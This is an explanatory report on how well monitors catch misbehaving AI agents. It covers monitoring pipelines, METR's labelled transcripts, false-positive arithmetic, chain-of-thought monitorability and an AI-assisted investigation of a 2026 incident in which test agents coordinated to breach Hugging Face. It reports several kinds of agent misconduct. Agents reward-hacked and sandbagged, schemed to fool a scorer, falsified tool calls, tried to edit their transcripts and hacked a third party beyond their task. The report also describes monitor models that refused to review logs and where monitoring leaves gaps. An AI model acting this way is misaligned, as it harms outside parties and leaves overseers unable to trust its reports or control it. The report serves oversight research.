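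Outsiders can learn little about the recall of the whole chain from developers' published figures. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts with planted misbehaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many then reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard transcripts that earlier ones flagged. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI thinks this tells outsiders little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

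The later stages may be the weakest, but outsiders can't tell. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has said it has not extensively evaluated the summary and human-review stages of its pipeline, and that it occasionally updates filters without evaluating the effect on recall. In the example above, the first two stages together catch 85.5% of real cases. If the last stage's recall could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, the whole chain's recall could be anywhere from 43% to 81%, even if the first two stages were measured very precisely.

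Tests of Anthropic's monitoring of training have a similar limit. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed (deliberately attacked, to look for weaknesses) one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction of synthetic attacks reach human review, what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. This would be clearly better than testing stages separately, because sending a synthetic attack through the whole chain measures overall recall directly, without assuming that misses are independent. It also tests the reviewers, provided they don't know which cases are synthetic. The value of the result depends on the quality of the attacks, however, and GovAI asks companies to make them resemble the real attacks they are worried about.

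### Activity that no monitor reads

Even a perfect chain misses any misbehaviour in activity it never receives. If 80% of misbehaviour occurs in monitored activity, overall recall falls from 73% to 58%. This share can be very different from the share of all traffic that is monitored.

OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, this monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents and less on research work such as training and testing. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards in these tests to measure how well the models could hack. So some of its most capable agents spent long periods trying to break into computers with less supervision than an ordinary coding assistant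 would get.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents first reached the public internet on 8 July and first extracted configuration data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. But it made this estimate after studying the attack, and says that hindsight helped its retrospective reviews recognise this type of behaviour. A page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, which the staff on call on 27 June did not do.

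Since the attack, OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

Anthropic had much the same gap. Its February 2026 risk report listed informal monitoring by employees as they worked, automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic concluded that its efforts to monitor and contain its agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had mostly just run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Both companies probably overlooked evaluations because a test inside a sealed environment seems to need less watching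 than an agent with access to real code.

A monitor may also read only a sample of the traffic it covers. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, the monitor that sees both the prompt and the output read 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest. Random sampling is far more likely to catch repeated behavior than a single act. If the monitor reads each tool call with an independent probability of 25%, it has a 25% chance of reading a single bad call and a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of reading at least one of ten is only 2%. Anthropic's other monitor reads all the longer reasoning that common agents produce, which helps if the agent wrote down what it was about to do.

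Developers do not always know where the gaps in their own monitoring are. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, with access similar to an employee's, and found previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic's first search for incidents like those it disclosed in July missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while collecting records to share with METR, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

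## How accurately AI monitors detect misbehaviour

To measure how much misbehaviour monitors catch in the records they do read, researchers need a collection of transcripts in which they already know whether the agent misbehaved. METR had no such collection when it began using AI monitors in its own evaluations, so it built one. Tests on that collection suggest that the best monitors catch most of the misbehaviour people have labelled. Their false alarms are manageable across a few hundred transcripts, but not across a million.

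### METR's labelled transcripts

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, drawn from 21 models and 403 tasks. Its labels mostly concern two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. For example, one agent asked to make a training script run faster skipped the training and linked to an existing model. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can.

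METR found 103 cases of reward hacking in runs it already had. It looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "hack", used some automated classification, and had people review every case. METR found no natural examples of serious sandbagging. To create some, it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext, solve only part of them, imitate a weaker model, or reason about whether to hold back, which produced 1,505 runs. The agent often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit the reasoning to hide them, for example by changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

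People confirmed that 1,014 other runs were benign. METR presumes the remaining 8,229 are benign too, but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so it scores monitors only on the runs that people reviewed.

The search for reward hacking probably makes monitors look somewhat more accurate than they are. The 103 cases exclude any hack that produced an ordinary score, contained none of the search terms and got past the classifier, so monitors are not penalised for missing such hacks. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 benign runs, so the measured false-positive rates mainly show how often monitors wrongly flag those two models' work.

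Each monitor read a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated for context, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR summarised the results as an AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

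The number of alerts an operator can expect depends on the score at which the monitor raises a flag, so it cannot be worked out from an AUROC alone. METR estimated that, during an evaluation, its staff could check the flags from a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, the best monitors had a recall of 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. The 87% has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points because it is based on only 103 cases of reward hacking.

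Some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent was asked to speed up a piece of code, but instead altered the clock so that time seemed to pass a thousand times more slowly. A comment in its code described this as shrinking the scorer's notion of time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR thinks better prompts, further training and more capable monitors would prevent many such failures.

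Most of the monitors also gave few scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, which makes them hard to tune. If a monitor gives 1% of good transcripts a 10, raising the threshold cannot bring the false-positive rate below 1%, because 10 is the highest score.

### Newer monitors and harder tests

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests with the models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every monitor recognised a case in which o3 rewrote the function that graded it so that any answer would pass, though they missed some subtler cases.

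Newer models may not account for all of the improvement in detecting reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a secondhand summary, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, and GPT-5 was also the best monitor in METR's study. METR did not let it reason before answering, which might explain the difference.

On sandbagging, the newer monitors did little better than METR's 78%. One plausible reason is that some of the transcripts contain too little evidence for any monitor to find, since an agent that stops trying can look just like one that has reached its limit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test, in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so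 reliably. The paper reports that methods that looked only at behaviour failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training the models on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which made them look as if they had been sandbagging. A monitor that reads one transcript has much less evidence than this team had, and METR itself advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging.

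Hall and Thompson also tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as monitors, but both refused to review the logs, so their accuracy as monitors is unknown. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results stayed comparable. Anyone deploying a monitor therefore has to decide how to handle refusals. If the system counts a refusal as "no problem found", recall falls, perhaps most for transcripts about hacking, which a cautious model may be especially likely to refuse to review.

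MALT consists of test tasks, most of which have a score that an agent can raise by cheating. Hall and Thompson therefore added a second dataset of risky actions that agents took for users outside tests. Ordinary work is harder to label because whether an action counts as misbehaviour can depend on what the user wanted. A monitor that does well on MALT may not do as well on ordinary work.

A monitor's scores can vary between datasets. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on reward-hacking examples from six public collections. The best had a combined AUROC of 0.962. But for the four strongest models that covered every collection, accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE than on the rest, and recall was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE are the two collections in which agents use tools over many steps, but the collections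 also differ in length, subject and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. Still, a developer who chose a monitor by its combined score would overestimate how well it detects reward hacking by agents.

The study left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average somewhat less than a word). Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long. Quan and colleagues also found that, at the same threshold, GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of clean examples, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2%. An operator who swaps one monitor for another therefore has to choose the threshold again.

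Subtle sabotage is harder still to detect, even for people with AI help. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors examined records of machine-learning experiments. They knew that half of the experiments had been deliberately sabotaged, and they had 90 minutes, an AI-written audit report and a coding assistant, but they still struggled to catch the sabotage. An auditor of real research would not know the rate of sabotage, and would normally expect it to be far lower.

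### Why most flags are false when misbehaviour is rare

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. These are about the best figures for sandbagging. Each day the monitor produces:

80% × 100 = 80 correct flags

5% × 999,900 ≈ 49,995 false flags

Only 80 of the 50,075 flags are correct, a precision of 0.16%, or about one in 626. If each flag takes a person ten minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 1,000 people an eight-hour day.

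Better recall would hardly help. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful runs with the same false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 0.2%. For half of the flags to be real, the monitor could raise only 80 false ones, so its false-positive rate would have to be:

80 ÷ 999,900 ≈ 0.008%

That is about 625 times lower than 5%. At other base rates, the same monitor's precision would be:

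| Share of runs that are bad | Share of flags that are real (80% recall, 5% false positives) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 25 | 40% |
| 7 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |

Real base rates vary across much of this range. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a rate of 0.7% for o3 across one set of tasks, but o3 eventually cheated in every run of one task from another set. The security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in its tests, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A 5% false-positive rate can therefore be good enough for detecting reward hacking in tests. Attacks on other companies' computers are presumably much rarer, so false alarms would overwhelm the people looking for such attacks. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real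 catches for Hall and Thompson's monitors. With the figures used here, that ratio would require 4% of runs to be bad, 400 times the rate in the example.

Several rounds of review can reduce the number of false alarms. If three monitors with these error rates all had to flag a case, and their errors were independent, they would leave about 51 real cases and 125 false alarms. That is few enough to review, but the monitors would have missed almost half of the real cases. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, because if one monitor flags legitimate security work, the next may well flag it too.

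Developers would also have trouble proving that a monitor had reached a false-positive rate of 0.008%, because a small test can't rule out a higher rate even if the monitor raises no false alarms. A monitor that raised none on MALT's 1,014 reviewed benign runs could still have a true rate as high as 0.3%. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* describes another set, with 550 benign runs, and a monitor with no false alarms on that set could have a rate as high as 0.5%. Establishing a rate of 0.008% would take about 37,500 benign transcripts with no false alarms, and the labels would have to be almost perfect. At MALT's estimated 6% error rate for unreviewed labels, more than 2,000 of those transcripts would be mislabelled.

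### Estimating how common a fault is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not good enough where catching nearly every case is important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A monitor can be useful for this even if most of its flags are wrong, because the estimate only requires knowing how often the monitor makes each kind of mistake, not which flags are wrong.

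Let *p* be the true share of bad transcripts. Specificity is the share of good transcripts that the monitor correctly leaves alone, so it equals one minus the false-positive rate. The share of transcripts that the monitor flags is then:

flagged = recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives a formula that epidemiologists know as the Rogan-Gladen correction, because they face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

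*p* = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a monitor flags 6% of transcripts, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Then:

*p* = (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3%

The raw figure of 6% was more than four times too high. But if the specificity is 0.94, one percentage point lower, the numerator becomes 0.06 + 0.94 − 1 = 0, so the estimate is also zero and false alarms would account for every flag. If the specificity is 0.96, the estimate doubles to 2.6%.

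A test set the size of MALT is too small to show which of these is right. With 1,014 benign runs, a measured specificity of 0.95 has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, enough to move the estimate from zero to about 3%. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point would require reviewing roughly 180,000 benign runs. Specificity may also differ in live work, where agents do different things.

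The correction is much more reliable for common faults. If the monitor flags 30% of transcripts, the corrected estimate is 33% if its specificity is 0.95 and 32% if it is 0.94. So Hall and Thompson's conclusion holds for common faults but not for rare ones. In the example with 100 harmful runs in a million, the monitor flags 5.0075% of transcripts. With no harmful runs, it would flag 5%, and nobody knows a monitor's specificity precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

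Developers can get a better estimate by having people read some of the flags. In the example where the monitor flags 6% of transcripts, suppose people check a random 500 flags and find that 89 (about 18%) are real. The share of all transcripts that are both flagged and bad is then 6% × 89/500, or about 1.07%. Dividing by the recall of 0.80 gives 1.3% again, with a margin of error from sampling of about a quarter of a percentage point. This method doesn't use the specificity, but it still depends on the recall and on people being able to tell whether a flag is right, which becomes harder as agents take on more difficult work.

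Changes in the rate of misbehaviour are also easier to measure than the rate itself. If the share of flagged transcripts rises from 6% to 7.5% and the monitor's error rates haven't changed, the true rate has risen by 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2 points, and a small error in the assumed specificity barely affects this result. Tracking changes over time is one aim of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 transcripts from real use of coding agents. Developers most want to know whether behaviour has changed when they release a new agent, but that is also when the monitor's error rates are most likely to change, because it may react differently to the new agent's writing style.

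### When reading the agent's reasoning helps

A monitor's accuracy depends partly on what the agent writes down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use an agent's chain of thought to determine if the agent is taking dangerous actions. This is narrower than faithfulness, since the chain of thought doesn't have to reflect everything that happened inside the model. But whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning has to appear in a form the monitor can read.

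In *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, monitors that read the agent's chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only its actions. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Giving weak monitors more computing time to think about a strong agent's work made them more accurate, and their accuracy rose faster with extra computing when they could read the agent's reasoning. This is encouraging for developers who want a cheap model to monitor an expensive one, though the extra computing uses up some of the saving. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor its reasoning about the answers also helped.

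The developer can also make the agent itself easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasons less. But the smaller model costs more to run, so a developer under commercial pressure has a reason not to choose it.

Seeing an agent's reasoning helps monitors detect some kinds of misbehaviour more than others. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, its monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging but detected reward hacking about as well as before. METR attributes this to the fact that a hack usually appears in the code, whereas a decision to hold back may appear only in the reasoning. The reward-hacking result is tentative because METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning.

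An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor, because it may contain a persuasive justification. *No One Monitor Fits All*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compared five monitoring strategies across five models and two types of task, and found that this sometimes happened on reward-hacking tasks. "Blind debate", in which the judge sees only the debaters' arguments about the agent and not the agent's transcript, had the best average result. It raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.31, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. For GPT-5, reading the transcript directly was enough. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker and cheaper model, gained less from any strategy.

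The effect of the agent's reasoning also seems to depend on the monitor's ability. Quan and colleagues found that removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered the stronger Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. A capable monitor can presumably compare the agent's account with what the agent did, while a weak one may accept the account or lose track of the evidence. Developers therefore have to test each monitor with and without the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes tracking the gap between the two results, because a shrinking gap may warn that agents' reasoning is becoming less informative.

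### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less

OpenAI reported a decline of this kind when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the LessWrong forum, explains that OpenAI tested the model both in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where Astra had a direct incentive to evade the monitor.

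OpenAI concludes in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that it has seen no sign of Astra hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. That makes deliberate concealment in normal use less likely, but the monitor loses the same information if the reasoning becomes less revealing for some other reason.

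The model's design may be one such reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes recurrent depth, a technique that leaves part of a model's reasoning outside natural language. The Information first reported the technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the reporting caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique.

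OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. That could make up for weaker monitoring. If a new agent misbehaves half as often but the monitor's recall falls from 80% to 60%, the monitor misses 40% of cases instead of 20%, so the number of missed cases stays the same. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate this for Astra. To the extent that its evaluations found violations by reading the model's reasoning, less revealing reasoning would also make Astra appear better behaved than it is.

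## Reconstructing what a large group of agents did

A monitor's accuracy on single transcripts is weak evidence of whether AI can explain how hundreds of agents came to act together. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to work that out from unlabelled transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, used AI agents for most of the reading. They published their analysis agents' mistakes along with their findings, so the investigation is also an unusually detailed test of AI-assisted oversight on a real incident.

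### The attack

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It intended each agent to work alone, and its chain-of-thought monitors were not running. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

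On 8 July, one agent found that it could create folders in a software store that all the agents used, and that other agents could see the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through this message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

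The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Many of them were working on assignments from one coordinating agent.

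They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next morning it found a way to make the company's server reveal its files, and by that afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's machines. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. Many agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

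A close reading of any one of these transcripts would probably have shown that the agent was cheating. Explaining why 700 agents attacked the same company was much harder, because it meant following messages from one transcript to another. An agent might be doing part of a task that a second agent had received from a third. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that began with the coordinating agent.

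### How the investigators used AI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. At 100,000 words a novel, one person would need about 38 years of full-time work to read them. The estimate may be too low, since it implies an average of about a million tokens per transcript.

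The investigators gave the work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed several levels of subagents. For example, to find out whether the attackers had tried to deceive people, the model first read every transcript in pieces. It listed the entries that seemed relevant, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, sometimes sent subagents to read whole transcripts, and wrote a report with the most notable examples. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps over the full collection.

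Speed mattered because the visits were short. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one sweep through all of them would take about 2.7 hours at the original limit and 16 minutes at the final one. The whole investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

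The analysis agents condensed a collection that nobody could read into well over 1,000 pages, which was still more than the investigators could read and check properly. At 500 words a page, one person would need about 35 hours just to read those pages, or nearly six hours of every day on site. The investigators had time to make only limited use of the results of some sweeps, including those on how the attackers organised their teams and joint projects.

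### Missing data and invented findings

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes were simple. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect their report to contain other errors they have not caught.

One check gives a rough idea of how much an agent could miss. During the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much of the attack these covered. They took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and found six. The original search had therefore missed at least half of the authors it could have found, and made the collection look less complete than it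 was. (The sample was tiny, and a larger check by OpenAI put the coverage at around 30%.)

The analysis agents did much better at this task on the third visit, when they had a fuller set of transcripts and were told to keep trying new methods if a search failed. They found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and the probable author of six more. This is a good use of AI because a person can check the answer by looking up the message in the transcript.

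The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the analysis agents helped build a method for estimating it from the occasions when an attacker had looked up the time. The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and comparing each with its estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

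The investigators had no comparable test for claims about the attackers' motives. Analysis agents labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They reported that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping their peers. They also tried to identify each agent's main motive, and chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

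Even so, the attackers probably did mostly want information about the scorer. They could already calculate their flags, so they had little need to steal answers, and this evidence does not depend on the labels. The percentages are much less certain than the general conclusion.

### Taking the attackers' side

A more worrying problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive.

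The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case. It replied that the first account might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had the board's approval and, as far as it knew, might also have had the repository owner's. The "board" was the message board where the attackers were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed to it.

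The attacker did have the board's approval, and neither analysis agent told an obvious lie. The mistake was to view the attack more favorably because of that approval. A reader who only checked the stated facts against the transcript would have found little wrong.

One plausible cause is that transcripts are full of the agents' own reasons for what they do, and a model that reads enough of these reasons may accept the assumptions behind them. Some attackers did treat the board as an authority. One asked the board for permission before emailing the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. The analysis agent that cited the board's approval may have picked up this way of thinking. If so, a second opinion from another copy of the same model will not reliably help, and in this case it was worse than the first.

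This bias is harder to correct because the charitable reading is sometimes right. Another attacker reasoned that loading some code a different way would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that the attacker was worried about a program that rejected malicious-looking content, not about a person. That may well be correct, but checking it would require understanding the surrounding code and messages, and the investigators were relying on AI because they had no time to do this for every case.

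This affects how far to trust one of the investigation's more reassuring findings. The sweeps suggested that the attackers often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. If GPT-5.6 Sol tended to explain away suspicious reasoning, it would have reported the same thing even if the attackers had reasoned about hiding from people more often. OpenAI's researchers had a similar impression, and their own scans for severe deception had found nothing notable at that point. But those scans also used automated monitors, so they are only partly independent evidence.

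The bias could also make the attackers look too impressive. They often announced their discoveries to each other as major breakthroughs, and Wijk and colleagues worry that the analysis agents' accounts exaggerated the attackers' skill and coordination. So it would be a mistake to correct for the bias by assuming everything was worse than the analysis agents reported.

### An investigator that might lie

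The investigation had no protection against analysis agents that deliberately misled it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysis agents, so the investigators were asking a model to report on copies of itself. Those copies had cooperated extensively with other agents on work they knew was unwanted. The investigators also thought reading about this cooperation might make an analysis agent more inclined to cooperate with the attackers.

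The investigators noticed no specific lies, but were not confident that they would have. If the analysis agents had deliberately slanted 1% of their findings, a random check of 50 findings would have had only about a 39% chance of including even one of the slanted ones. Even then, the investigators might have taken it for an ordinary mistake. In the approval case, a model that wanted to protect the attackers could have written exactly the same thing as one that had merely absorbed their point of view.

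### Why spot checks were hard

The accuracy of these findings matters to more people than the three investigators. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR's information about this incident came largely through analysis agents.

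The investigators tried to check the most important claims themselves, but the raw material was difficult to understand. This is the message that started the board:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The agent that wrote the message was asking for ideas because no other part of the target program used the output of the faulty code, so the fault could not reveal the flag. Someone who saw only the message would be unlikely to work that out. Other agents often understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. A human reader had to search the transcript for the context.

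Even careful readers could get basic facts wrong. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the attackers' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was part of an agent's name and usually referred to the coordinating agent.

The analysis agents' reports were also often hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Checking the examples in a report can show whether they are accurate, but not whether the agent chose the right ones. The investigators read some parts of transcripts at random, but an analysis agent had picked out most of the passages they read, so its idea of what was interesting shaped theirs.

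Spot checks worked better when a sweep produced only a few cases. One sweep searched for attackers that had considered warning a human about the hacking or cheating. It returned ten cases, few enough for three people to check, and the investigators judged that between three and six were real. The agent did not go on to warn anyone in any of these. There was too much material outside the sweep's results for three people to check it all.

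### Falsified transcripts

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the command or result shown differed from what really happened. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer they expected to read their transcripts, and the investigators found no sign that they meant to deceive people. But people and monitors read the same transcripts, so the falsified calls would have deceived them too.

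Falsified transcripts are a more serious problem for oversight than incomplete ones. A reader may notice a gap in a transcript, or at least allow for one, but even an honest and attentive analysis agent may report a fabricated tool call as a command the attacker ran. The only way to detect the falsification may be to compare the transcript with another record or find traces of the alteration.

The investigators could not rule out more subtle falsification. They doubted there was much, because they found only crude attempts and would expect agents that had learned to falsify transcripts undetectably to have left some moderately sophisticated ones too. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes the sweeps could detect moderately sophisticated attempts. The sweep that counted falsified transcripts found 96 and is known to have missed several more, including one by the agent that founded the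 message board, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%.

The agents also tried to edit existing entries in their transcripts, because they had often seen the correct flag by cheating and expected this to count against them in scoring. The investigators found many such attempts but no successful ones up to 13 July, the last day they examined. They have less information about what happened afterwards, when agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems. When OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, agents already had administrator access to the machines that stored the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

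### What emerged on the third visit

OpenAI and the investigators had planned for two days on site. If the work had ended then, the report would have left out some of its most important findings. The investigators learned about the falsified tool calls, the coordinating agent and the overall structure of the attackers' projects only on their third visit. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote in a post on X that they reached a decent understanding of many of these only on the last day of that visit.

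Part of the problem was missing data. OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it used a simpler, broader search for any agent in the tests whose transcript mentioned the message board. This found nearly all of the agents involved and let the investigators trace most messages to their authors, which showed which agents were giving work to which others.

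But a shortage of data is only part of the explanation. On the second visit, the investigators had already used AI to search all of the roughly 285 transcripts for attempts to deceive humans, but the agents were trying to deceive a scorer. If 7% of those transcripts contained falsified tool calls, about 20 did. The investigators added a search for transcript tampering only after they came across examples while following up other results.

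An AI sweep can therefore do what people ask and still miss something important that a slightly different question would have found. Wijk and colleagues also had an agent search all of the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some useful examples of conflict between the attackers, but many of its claims did not hold up under closer examination. Narrow questions required people to know roughly what they were looking for, while broad ones produced more answers that people had to check.

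### OpenAI's terms of access

Some of these problems came from the conditions the investigators worked under. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not look into whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation's scope also excluded whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

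OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited exact quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the omissions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Critics have argued that an investigation on these terms is not really independent, because a company that dislikes the result can refuse to let the same people in next time. The investigators themselves worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice with more data and, as the newsletter Platformer points out, it did not have to make this much public.

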